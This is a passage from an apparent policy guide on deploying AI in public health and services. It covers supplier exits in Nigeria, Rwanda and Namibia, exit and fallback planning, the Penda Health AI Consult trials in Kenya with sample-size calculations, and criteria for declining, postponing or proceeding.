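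Local servers would protect Kenya's data from a decision in Washington, but not from a local contractor who has the only passwords. A Nigerian consulting firm used its own staff to track HIV drug stocks and patient information in the northern state of Kebbi for a USAID-backed project. When the money stopped in 2025, the firm had not given the state the laptops, the log-in details or the lists. Osayi's *We Lost Access to Our Own Data* quotes Kangiwa Haruna, a doctor who has worked in the state's public health service for over 20 years, as saying "we are working blind" when deciding which drugs to order and where to send them.

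Health facilities in Kebbi ran out of essential medicines, but the aid had also paid for medicines and staff, so the missing data cannot explain all of the shortage. Osayi works for EngenderHealth, a charity that had worked with USAID, and he calls in his article for the funding to return. Haruna's other request, for a handover of data, devices and passwords before a project ends, would have cost very little.

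### Babylon's exit from Rwanda

A popular service can also end because its supplier runs out of money. Babylon, a British company, ran a remote medical service in Rwanda called Babyl. An AI chatbot assessed the severity of patients' symptoms and helped arrange consultations with doctors. In March 2020 the company signed a ten-year agreement with the government. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda*, by Furere, Absolomon and colleagues, reports that the service reached 450 of the country's 510 primary health facilities.

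By August 2020, 2 million people had enrolled in Babylon's digital health service in Rwanda, and about half of them had used it. The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023) gives 2.4 million registered users and more than 3.5 million consultations by August 2023. Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy* gives a higher figure of 2.8 million users at the end of 2022, about a fifth of the population. Many registered users had never had a consultation, so ICTworks overstated the loss when it wrote that a fifth of Rwandans lost digital health services overnight.

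A rescue deal for Babylon collapsed on 7 August 2023. That day, Rwanda's health minister met the head of Babyl to draw up a contingency plan. The service stopped around 7 September, according to a former employee quoted by allAfrica. The ten-year agreement had lasted three and a half years.

The ministry told people to go to their nearest health facility. The health centres could serve as a fallback because they had kept running alongside Babyl. Telecare Aware cites the company's claim of 4,000 consultations a day. If all those patients had gone to Rwanda's 499 health centres, each centre would have seen about eight more people a day on average. Some would probably have stayed at home, since rural users told Furere's team that each avoided trip saved them about $2 to $3.

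Patients' records were a bigger weakness. Health workers could not see Babyl's consultation records even while the service was running, so people who returned to their health centre probably arrived without that part of their medical history.

Furere and colleagues describe the closure as a halt for redesign and conclude that poor links with health centres and dependence on donors contributed to it. But they finished their interviews in January 2023, months before the closure, so the interviews are weak evidence of why the service ended, though good evidence of what users and staff disliked. The parent company's collapse is enough to explain the timing. Good care did not prevent the closure either. ICTworks argues that distance improved some clinical decisions because clinicians felt less pressure to agree to patients' requests.

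Rwanda does not seem to have launched a direct replacement for Babyl. The health ministry has since launched its own AI-powered applications, including e-Buzima, which shares patient records among public facilities, according to The New Times' *Rwanda launches AI powered mobile apps to improve health services*. E-Buzima could fill the gap in records that Babyl left, but it does not connect patients with doctors remotely. It is mainly meant to eliminate paper records, so the ministry will need a different fallback from the one Kenyan clinics used in 2025.

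### When the supplier owns the model

Many AI services use a *hosted model*, which runs on the supplier's computers. A clinic's software sends each question over the internet and receives an answer, so the clinic never has a copy of the model. The supplier can raise the price, or it can retire the model, after which requests may fail. The clinic can also lose access because of an unpaid bill, a new rule on medical uses, sanctions against the country or the supplier's closure.

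Some of these events would do more damage than others. The imagined district has 40 clinics, 200,000 visits a year and an upkeep budget of $78,800. If the model fee tripled, the district would pay $16,000 more a year, about a fifth of that budget. If the supplier retired the model, two clinicians would need about a week to check its replacement on 500 test cases, at ten minutes each.

A sudden cut-off is worse because the district has no time to prepare. Suppose it needs four weeks to choose and contract a new supplier, one week to test the new model and two weeks to retrain staff. With 30 days' notice, clinics would be without the system for nearly three weeks. With no notice, they would be without it for seven weeks and about 27,000 visits. A small district buying on standard online terms may be unable to negotiate a longer notice period, but a ministry buying for every district has a better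 chance.

Switching to another model is much quicker if the district has kept its own copies of the developers' instructions, the local guidelines the model draws on, and the test cases with agreed answers. If the supplier has adapted a model using the clinics' data, the district may not be able to download the adapted model, but it can keep the training examples and reuse them. The district also needs to know who owns the model, because the company that sold it a chatbot may be renting the model from another company.

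An *open-weight model* is one whose developer lets anyone download it. Once the district has its own copy, no supplier can retire it, but the district then depends on its own computers and technicians. The district could also keep such a model on a few laptops as a fallback, provided the model has passed the same tests.

### Withdrawing a system on purpose

A deployer may also need to stop a system that its supplier is willing to keep running. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 cases in which critics wanted an organisation to stop building or using an algorithm because it caused or might cause harm. They use "abandonment" to mean either withdrawing an algorithm or deciding not to develop it. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, and the other 16 were still in use.

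The 60% figure is not a general success rate for such campaigns, because Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public documentation, mostly from the United States, and counted a product as abandoned if at least one customer had dropped it.

They identified six phases, which can overlap or repeat:

1. *Discovery.* People learn that the algorithm exists or that it is doing harm.
2. *Diagnosis.* Critics gather evidence by testing its outputs or finding out how officials and designers made their choices.
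3. *Dissemination.* They publicise the evidence through the press, protests or social media.
4. *Dialogue.* The owner responds, sometimes by denying the harm at first.
5. *Decision.* The owner repairs the algorithm, leaves it alone or stops using it, or a court or new law forces it to stop.
6. *Death.* The organisation moves to another way of working, and people who were harmed seek redress.

In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that some disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. One of them wrote to the state asking it to turn the algorithm off and go back to human assessors. Nobody in the state could explain the cuts. The state stopped using the algorithm three years later, after a court ruled against it, and officials scrambled to set up a new process. Johnson and colleagues found that organisations could drop a stand-alone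 chatbot much more easily than an algorithm built into official decisions. They recommend that owners design and budget for a back-up plan.

Jordan's Takaful algorithm, which selects families for cash assistance, is closer to the case of Kenya's insurance premiums. The government refused to publish the indicators the algorithm used, so critics could not test it properly, and it was still in use when the study came out.

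Stopping an algorithm rarely undoes its past decisions. In most cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, the owners did not revisit them. In one exception, British exam boards responded to protests by replacing algorithm-adjusted A-level grades with teachers' assessments. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut, while hundreds of others got nothing. A deployer can correct past decisions only if it has a record of them. If Kenya withdrew its premium model, for example, it would need each family's answers, estimate and bill to work out whom it had overcharged.

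Some withdrawn systems come back under another name. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, software meant to predict crime, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. In 2023 SoundThinking, another police technology company, bought Geolitica's intellectual property and kept versions of the software in use. A ministry can guard against this by recording what a withdrawn system did as well as its name. An official who reads "a model that estimates a family's income to set its bill" in the record can then recognise a similar proposal from another company.

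### Namibia's cancelled contract

Namibia's government stopped an AI project about seven weeks after agreeing to it. On 30 June 2026, the agriculture ministry completed an agreement worth about N$40 million (US$2.4 million) with 6th Grain, a US company, to monitor maize, millet, sorghum and wheat using satellite images and AI. According to Namib Times' *US Company Secures N$43 million Crop Monitoring Contract in Namibia* (2026), the US Embassy said that 6th Grain would hand over the software and AI models and train staff so that the ministry could run the system itself. The plan would have addressed the ownership problem that Kenya had.

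On 19 August the ministry announced that it had terminated the agreement. Xinhua's *Namibia terminates U.S. agritech deal over legal, procedural concerns* (2026) quotes an official, Romeo Muyunda, as saying that the agreement "did not meet the requisite legal and procedural requirements" for government contracts. He gave no technical reason. The headline of Whitehead's *Namibia Cancels N$40m AI Crop Monitoring Deal Over Procurement Failures* (2026) also mentions concerns about data sovereignty, meaning national control of data. The ministry's statement does not mention them, although critics had asked whether a foreign company should run a "strategic national project".

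The cancellation also drew criticism from The Namibian newspaper. Its editorial, carried by allAfrica, objected that the Cabinet had ordered the cancellation and argued that legal faults in a contract should go through the procedure set out in law. *Govt weighs action against official over N$40m AI deal* (Smith, 2026) reported that the ministry was investigating who had authorised the agreement.

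In September, 6th Grain's lawyers demanded US$855,000, more than a third of the contract's value. allAfrica's *Namibia* (2026), an article from the newspaper New Era, divides the claim into $480,000 for work including a first report, $125,000 for half-finished software and $250,000 for commercial and reputational harm. The company denied that the agreement was invalid and threatened to sue if the government did not pay by 25 September. It also offered to drop the claim if the ministry reinstated the contract, according to a second article carried by allAfrica. These are the company's own figures, and a court might award much less or nothing.

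The case illustrates how leaving a project can cost money even before the system is in use, though it is not evidence about whether AI crop monitoring would have worked in Namibia. A deployer can limit this cost by finishing the legal review before signing and by agreeing in the contract what it will owe if the project stops after each stage. The contract should also give the deployer everything it has paid for, including unfinished code.

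### An exit plan

The best time to write an exit plan is before signing the contract, while the supplier still wants the work and the funder still has money to spend.

| Item | What the deployer needs | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A full weekly copy, in a common file format, on a computer it controls; a log of the decisions that the system influenced | Someone who does not work for the supplier opens the latest copy and finds 20 patients |
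| Fallback | Paper forms or a simpler tool, and staff who still know how to use them | Switch the system off for a week |
| Log-ins and code | Administrator passwords, code, model instructions and the legal right to use them | The deployer's technician reinstalls the system on a spare machine |
| Stop trigger | Written numbers or events that require a stop | Two people apply it separately to last month's figures and agree |
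| Person with power to stop | A named official and a deputy, with written authority | Time how long it takes from a phone call to the system being off |

Handing over data every week is safer than promising to do it when the project ends, because a contractor that has lost its funding may have no staff left to do it. But each extra copy of HIV records could be stolen or leaked, so the local copy needs encryption and a short list of people who can open it.

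Suppliers that will not hand over their code may agree to *escrow*, in which a third party keeps a copy and releases it if the supplier closes. Escrow would not have been enough to save Babyl, whose service depended on over 600 staff, including doctors and nurses. For that kind of service, the deployer needs the patients' records and a plan for who would treat the patients next.

A stop trigger works best as a number. The imagined district checks about 83 answers a month, and about 5% of them are normally wrong. If the rule is to stop at ten or more wrong answers in a month, chance alone would trigger it about once in ten years. If the true error rate jumped to 20%, the rule would have about a 98% chance of catching it in the first month. Smaller rises would show up only over several months of results. Some single events, such as the system recommending a dangerous dose for a child, should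 also trigger a stop.

Stopping can also harm patients. If a tool prevents many more mistakes than it makes, a month without it could do more damage than the fault that triggered the stop. The rule could therefore require an immediate pause and a decision within, say, five working days on whether to repair, limit or withdraw the system.

The person who orders a pause should have to explain the decision in writing, but should not need permission from the supplier or funder, since both may have reasons to keep the system running. Agreeing in advance on what triggers a pause makes it harder for officials to ignore a dangerous system or for politicians to cancel a useful one because it has become unpopular.

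### Switching the system off for a week

An untested fallback may fail when clinics need it. The paper forms may be out of print, and nurses hired since the launch may never have used them. A deployer can test the fallback by switching the system off in two clinics for a week. During a one-day test, staff can postpone awkward tasks until the next morning, but a week usually includes the busiest clinic day, a drug order and a report to the district.

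1. The district picks a week without an outbreak or vaccination campaign, tells staff and puts an experienced clinician on call.
2. On Monday morning, the person with power to stop the system orders the technician to turn it off. Neither of them asks the supplier for help.
3. Staff use the fallback. An observer records how many patients they see, how long each visit takes and what information they can't find.
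4. The on-call clinician can restart the system at any time if a patient is at risk.
5. The following week, staff copy the paper records into the system, and the observer counts how many are missing.

Each clinic in the imagined district sees about 96 patients a week. If the two clinics in the drill manage only 80 each, the fallback reduces visits by 16 per clinic per week. Over a seven-week gap between suppliers, 40 clinics would lose about 4,500 visits. The district could then decide whether to pay for temporary staff or simplify the forms.

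If officials think a week without the system would be too dangerous even for two clinics, they should improve the fallback before adding more, because a supplier's collapse would shut down the system in every clinic at once, with no clinician on call.

The drill may also show that queues do not grow and staff do not slow down without the system. A week in two clinics is too short to detect missed diagnoses, so this result would not prove that the system is useless, but it would be a good reason to test whether it is worth its cost.

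## Running a trial that can end in refusal

A deployer can test whether a system helps patients by running a trial that compares patients whose clinicians have the system with similar patients whose clinicians don't. Researchers have tested one AI tool this way twice, in the Kenyan clinic network where so few at-risk patients had a diabetes test. The two studies' results seem to conflict, mostly because the researchers used different measures.

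Penda Health runs the 16 private clinics and built the tool, AI Consult, into its electronic patient records. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training instead of a doctor's degree. Each time the officer completes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. A green mark means the model found no problem. A yellow bell offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red warning stays on the screen until the officer acknowledges it, but the officer still makes every decision.

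### The first study

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to about half of the clinical officers in each of 15 clinics, chosen at random. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. A panel of 108 doctors graded the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which officers had it. From March onwards, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

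Error rates are *process measures*, which record how people do their work. Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit to collect an *outcome measure*, which records what happens to the people being served. Among patients whose officers had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose officers did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. Penda reached fewer than four in ten patients, so the calls are weak evidence about whether the tool helped them.

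The error rates attracted most of the attention. An opinion article on the development news site Devex recalled that the study "felt like a turning point" for people who had waited years for evidence of AI's effect on health outcomes, although the study had found no significant change in patients' health.

Coaching may explain some of the fall in errors. In February, officers who had the tool and some training but no coaching made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without the tool, but neither difference was statistically significant. In March, Penda began coaching the officers who had the tool and told each one how often they left a red warning unresolved compared with their peers. Regular feedback might have improved care without any AI, but no group received feedback alone. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the doctors who graded the notes and took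 part in the analysis, which is a good reason to want an independent test.

### Grading the notes or examining the patient

Doctors who grade notes can judge only what the clinician wrote down. By the end of the study, officers with AI Consult were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for those without it. Longer notes can come from a more careful examination or just from more typing.

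*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of judging care at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each of 660 patients and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A clinic doctor examined the same patient, decided the actual treatment and later graded both plans, which were not labelled as original or revised. For 59 of the patients, academic doctors also graded the plans from the written records.

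The academic doctors found errors in 63% of the original plans and in 16 percentage points fewer of the revised ones. The clinic doctors, who graded the plans for the same 59 patients, found a drop of less than four points, which could easily be chance. Across all the plans they graded in random order, the clinic doctors found errors in 64% of the originals and almost as many of the revisions. The language model also led health workers to order 27 extra anaemia tests, only one of which was positive. Yet in 95% of visits, the health workers said the model had helped them provide better care, so their opinion is a poor guide to whether it did.

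The academic doctors may still have been right. They had more training, and much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, who can take years to benefit from treatment. But the clinic doctors had met the patients and may have had good reason to doubt that a more aggressive treatment would work for them. Nobody can tell which group was right without following the patients for longer.

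### The randomised trial

Between April and July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Their main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 and kept trying those who didn't answer, so they lost touch with only about 1%. Two family doctors judged each reported failure without knowing whether the officer had used AI.

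Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control arm (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference was not statistically significant because the interval includes 1.

The process measures improved again. Kenyan family doctors graded the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that they rated a diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high for officers with the tool. The gains were similar for treatment plans and the completeness of the notes.

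The doctors also reviewed 1,000 visits in which the tool had given a red warning. They rated 49% of the warnings definitely safe and appropriate, 42% mostly so, and about 4% to some degree unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these visits, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The doctors judged the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases, so a lot of good advice probably went unused.

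### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly against AI, and the adjusted ratio is 0.77, in its favour. The two ratios probably differ because the two arms had different mixes of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the AI arm will have more failures even if the tool helps. An invented example with two clinics shows how this works.

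| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 20 of 400 (5.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 44 of 1,400 (3.1%) | 35 of 1,400 (2.5%) |

AI does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients went to the clinic with more failures. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues' adjustment in effect compares patients within the same clinic and also allows for some officers having more failures than others.

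The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, and it was the trial's main analysis. But it depends on a statistical model, and a result that changes direction after adjustment deserves extra caution. A deployer can make such a reversal less likely by randomising officers separately within each clinic, as Penda did for the first study, and checking during the trial that both arms are enrolling similar numbers at each clinic.

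### No benefit, a small benefit or a late one

Perhaps the tool made no difference to patients. Officers with AI Consult were no more likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly, diagnose high blood pressure or refer malnourished children to a nutritionist. Better advice also changes little for patients who would have recovered anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with common conditions, many of which clear up by themselves.

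The benefit may instead have been real but too small for the trial to detect. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Five fewer per 1,000 would be about 2,000 fewer failures a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

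The trial may also have underestimated the benefit. It began in the same network four days after the first study ended, so many of the officers in the control arm had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult. Korom and colleagues found that officers learned to avoid mistakes before the tool flagged them. If those habits lasted, patients in the control arm received better care than usual.

The trial offers little support for a delayed benefit. Fourteen days may be too short to see a benefit, because controlling blood pressure or diabetes prevents strokes and blindness years later. But those gains would have to start with more diagnosis and treatment, and the AI arm did no better than the control arm on either. Officers with the tool started treatment for 17% of patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, compared with 24% in the control arm, and they ordered no more diabetes tests.

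Agweyu and colleagues concluded that the tool was safe but did not reduce treatment failure, and that any benefit is probably modest. The senior author, Bilal Mateen, who is also the chief AI officer of PATH, the trial's sponsor, called the findings "reassuring but also sobering". Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is the adjusted change in the odds of failure, with an interval from a 45% fall to an 8% rise. The raw number of failures went up.

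The same article describes a benefit that a trial of this size cannot measure. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Such cases are rare, and one case cannot show how often the tool finds a problem or distracts an officer from one.

### How many patients a trial needs

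A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. For a trial that randomises individual patients, the usual formula is

patients per arm = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the failure rate without the tool and p₂ is the rate with it. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power.

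A trial needs about 10,800 patients per arm to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005².

Penda could not randomise patients one by one, because an officer who learned something from the tool would use it with the next patient too. When officers are randomised instead, the trial needs more patients, since people who see the same officer tend to have similar results. The increase is the *design effect*:

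design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per officer, and ρ measures how alike the results of one officer's patients are, from 0 (no more alike than those of patients seen by different officers) to 1 (identical). Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer, which implies a ρ of about 0.0056. This slight similarity raises the required sample from 10,800 to 16,200 patients per arm.

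| Fall to detect | Patients per arm, randomising patients | Both arms, with a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 32,000 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 219,000 |
| Death or hospital admission, 0.4% to 0.3% | 55,000 | 164,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, and set a target of 9,000 patients to allow for dropouts. On their assumptions, a trial of that size had only about a one in three chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%. So the result is good evidence that the tool did not halve treatment failures, but weak evidence that it had no effect.

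Mateen told the American broadcaster NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The table gives 32,000, probably because the two numbers refer to different outcomes. PATH had hired two academics to calculate how many patients the trial would need to detect a reduction in serious events such as hospital admissions and deaths, which are much rarer than treatment failures. Their answer was more than 100,000, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

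Enrolling more patients at Penda would not have been enough to detect even a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, because each extra patient of the same officer adds less new information than the one before. If ρ is 0.0056, 50 officers per arm cannot provide more information than about 8,900 independent patients, however many people they see, and each arm needs 10,800. With 90 patients per officer, the trial would need 180 officers per arm, or 360 in all. Penda had 103 in the trial, so other clinic networks would have had to join.

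### What to decide before the first patient

The trial should measure an outcome that matters to patients and that people with no stake in the tool can check. Return visits alone would be a poor choice because they can make unnecessary prescribing look better. In the first study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (8%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted. Agweyu and colleagues reduced this problem by phoning everyone and having doctors judge each reported failure.

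At least one arm should get the best non-AI alternative. Both studies compared AI Consult with usual care, although Penda had already tried something simpler. Around 2019 it added automatic reminders for some common conditions to its electronic records. Within a year, while other quality work was under way, its clinicians' adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. The reminders covered too few conditions to replace AI Consult. But a third arm with reminders, coaching and feedback would have shown how much the language model added, though it would have required 50% more patients.

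The clinics in the trial should resemble those that will use the system later, with their usual staff and internet connections. Agweyu and colleagues kept staff conditions realistic by giving officers no incentive to follow the advice. But Penda is a private urban network with regular clinical audits and years of experience with electronic records. The Brazilian essay trial similarly used schools that were ready for online technology. Even at Penda, AI Consult became slow when many officers used it at once, until engineers rewrote part of the software. A deployer can choose the trial clinics by lottery from all those due to receive the system, and give them only the technical support that the others will get.

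The deployer also needs a written threshold for the result. One way to set it is

smallest worthwhile benefit = extra cost per 1,000 visits ÷ cost of preventing one failure another way

The imagined district's system costs about $394 per 1,000 visits. If follow-up calls from a nurse could prevent treatment failures for $100 each, the AI system would have to prevent about four failures per 1,000 visits to be as good a use of the money.

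Penda's result shows why this rule has to be set before the result is known. The estimate of five would justify expansion under a rule that requires a best estimate of at least four, but not under one that also requires the interval to exclude zero. Anyone who chose the rule after seeing the result could get either answer. The stricter rule suits systems that are expensive or hard to remove, while the looser one may be reasonable for a cheap tool with no sign of harm.

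The threshold should also cover stopping early. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, a safety board could recommend suspension if patients seemed to be coming to harm. The trial had no formal rule for stopping because of the tool's benefits, since the tool only advised clinicians. A deployer who wants to check for benefits during a trial should fix the number of checks in advance. Testing for a difference five times at the usual 5% level gives about a 14% chance of finding one when none exists, so early checks need much stronger evidence than the final one.

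Whoever writes the threshold should gain nothing from expansion. That excludes the vendor, the project team and any funder that has already announced a larger programme. A university statistician or government auditor on a fixed fee would be better, and could publish the rule in a trial registry before enrolment starts. The clinics also need to be able to accept a refusal without losing the whole grant, because otherwise their managers have a strong reason to argue that the tool passed. The funder can remove this pressure by agreeing to spend the remaining money on the non-AI alternative.

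People close to the Penda trial, and its funder, also had reasons to hope for expansion. Two of the trial's authors held stock options in the company, and Mateen told NPR that he is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. In January 2026, five months before the results came out, it joined OpenAI in a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics by 2028 (Fortune, 2026). In September it committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI for health workers, farmers and teachers (Bishop, 2026).

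None of this discredits the trial. The paper reported a disappointing result plainly, and neither the foundation nor OpenAI had any role in the trial's design or analysis. The foundation's programmes also cover much more than one tool, and it may have known the result by January, since the paper was submitted in December. But without a threshold agreed beforehand, it is hard to say whether the result was a reason to expand, to wait or to stop.

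### When a full trial costs too much

A trial of 32,000 patients makes no sense for a single district. If following up each patient cost $5 (an invented figure), the trial would cost $160,000, about twice what the imagined district would spend on the system in a year. The same trial would cost about 4% of the $3.9 million a year that a ministry would spend to use the system in 50 such districts. Small deployers can pool patients in a shared trial, or use weaker evidence and commit less money.

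A narrower trial can be much smaller. Suppose 30% of a clinic's patients with high blood pressure have it under control after six months, and the deployer wants to know whether a tool can raise this to 40%. The same formula gives about 350 patients per arm, or 530 with a design effect of 1.5. The result would apply only to blood pressure, but controlling blood pressure may be the deployer's main reason for buying the tool.

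A process measure is enough when earlier research has firmly linked it to an outcome. If a reminder system gets more children vaccinated against measles, nobody needs another trial to show that the vaccine works. Research has not established such a link between the quality of a doctor's notes and patients' recovery, and the Penda trial is a reason to doubt that one exists.

The Nigerian method is a good way to test advice before patients depend on it. It compares plans made with and without AI for the same patient, so differences between patients don't affect the comparison, and a doctor decides the actual treatment. Abaluck and colleagues had funding for only about 500 patients and still learned that the advice barely improved the plans. This method can't show whether patients recover faster, but a tool that fails at this stage probably isn't worth a larger trial.

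A deployer can also run the tool silently, recording its warnings without showing them to staff and later checking them against patient outcomes. Penda did this for the officers without AI Consult in the first study. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain, died after the tool had recorded several red warnings that the officer could not see. Korom and colleagues judged that following the warnings might have prevented the death. A silent test should therefore be short, and a clinician should read the most serious warnings the same day.

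A deployer that has already decided to expand can still choose by lottery which clinics go first, as Andhra Pradesh did with its smartcards. The clinics still waiting serve as a comparison group, and the only extra cost is collecting the same data from both groups. This works only if the deployer is willing to cancel the later stages.

Trials can also be too slow for the technology. The Penda trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and its results appeared in June 2026, when much better models than GPT-4o were available. A contract can require researchers to give the deployer their results within weeks, well before a journal publishes them. The trial plan can also let the supplier switch models once a new one passes a fixed set of local test cases. The trial would then measure the whole service, including how officers respond to advice, which is likely to change more slowly than the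 model.

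## Deciding whether to decline, postpone, reduce or proceed

A trial is the last of eight checks, and their results rarely agree. A tool might make few dangerous mistakes and suit the clinics well, yet have no funding in its third year. For each check, the table shows which finding supports declining, postponing, reducing or proceeding.

| Check | Decline | Postpone | Reduce the scope | Proceed |
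|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Even perfect answers would change nothing | A later step needs fixing first, such as a lack of test kits | Answers would help with some conditions only | Staff have spare capacity and act on good advice |
| Alternatives | A simpler method does as well for less | Nobody has priced the best alternative | AI does better on part of the job | The extra results are worth the extra cost |
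| Errors | Harm to the worst-off group exceeds the limit, and no safeguard would fix it | Nobody has measured the error rate | The model is safe for suggesting but not for deciding | Harm stays under the limit |
| Place | Nobody has the money or power to close a wide gap | Someone has a funded plan but hasn't finished the work | Only some sites are ready | The system works in tests on site |
| Staff | Nobody could notice a dangerous answer or stop the system | Key posts are vacant | Staff can supervise only a narrow tool | Named people and deputies have the skill, time and authority |
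| Upkeep | Nobody will pay after the grant | The payer has promised money but not budgeted it | The budget covers a smaller service | The payer's budget covers the full amount |
| Ending | Stopping would leave people worse off than before, with no remedy | Nobody has tested the fallback | The fallback works at some sites only | Staff coped in a week-long drill |
| Trial | The result shows harm or rules out a worthwhile benefit | The result is too uncertain, and a better trial is possible | The benefit appears only in a group named in advance | The result meets the threshold set beforehand |

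The problem, errors, staff and upkeep rows can each decide the outcome alone. A cheap system does not help if nobody can act on its answers, and a limit on harm would mean little if savings elsewhere could override it. The errors row would have stopped Kenya's premium algorithm, because the government's consultants could not say how accurate their adjusted version was.

The deployer weighs the other four rows together. For example, a slow connection may be tolerable if the tool is much better than the alternative. But harm found in a trial, or a gap that stops the system from running at all, rules out proceeding regardless of the rest.

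Declining a project whenever it fails the check in any row would also reject some good systems. Suppose each check wrongly fails one good system in ten, and the mistakes are independent. Four checks would then reject 34% of good systems, and eight would reject 57%. A deployer should therefore repeat a failed check before declining a project because of it.

A finding in the "decline" column often applies to the full project but not to a smaller one. The smaller version needs to be assessed separately against the table, since its costs and staffing are different. Postponing requires a condition, a date and a person responsible for checking whether the condition has been met. Without these, a postponement can last for years without anyone having to justify it.

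Nobody has tested these rules against past projects. They are most useful for showing where people disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

### Official guidance on when to stop

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary framework for organisations that build or use AI. Under it, everyone involved shares responsibility for judging whether AI is "an appropriate or necessary tool" for the purpose. Its core lists results that an organisation should achieve, including a decision on whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST's companion advice, *Manage*, adds that AI may not be the right solution to a given problem and that organisations should consider workable non-AI alternatives when they plan how to manage risks.

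NIST tells organisations to halt development and deployment if the risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already happening, until they can manage it. This is closer to a pause than a refusal. NIST also gives non-AI alternatives a limited role, as a way to reduce harm, so a harmless tool that helps nobody could pass. It has no rule for how much better than a checklist the AI has to be. NIST is revising the framework, so these details may change.

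UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021, has a stricter test. Under its proportionality principle, the use of AI must not go beyond what is "necessary to achieve a legitimate aim". It also rules out social scoring and mass surveillance completely, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI*. The recommendation does not legally bind governments.

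For everything else, the decision depends largely on what "necessary" means. Read literally, it would rule out Brazil's essay software, because people can mark essays too. Lawyers usually apply proportionality to intrusions on people's rights, and ask whether a less intrusive method would do. On that reading, the principle seriously constrains a system that collects details of every family's belongings, but hardly affects a weather forecast. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) puts the proportionality screening right after the project description and before the sections on governance, early enough for a team to drop the idea before investing much in it.

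Many aid agencies and charities endorse the Principles for Digital Development, nine guidelines for technology projects that include understanding the existing ecosystem, designing with people, building for sustainability, and anticipating and mitigating harms. The principles are mainly advice on running a digital project well, and none is an instruction to stop. However, a team that studied the existing ecosystem carefully might find no reason to build anything.

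### How organisations decide in practice

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies for systems that organisations had dropped. They found 91, dating from 2016 to 2025. In 77 cases (85%), the organisation stopped only after deployment. About 5% ended at the proposal stage and another 5% during a pilot. Ethical concerns, such as discrimination or surveillance, contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions.

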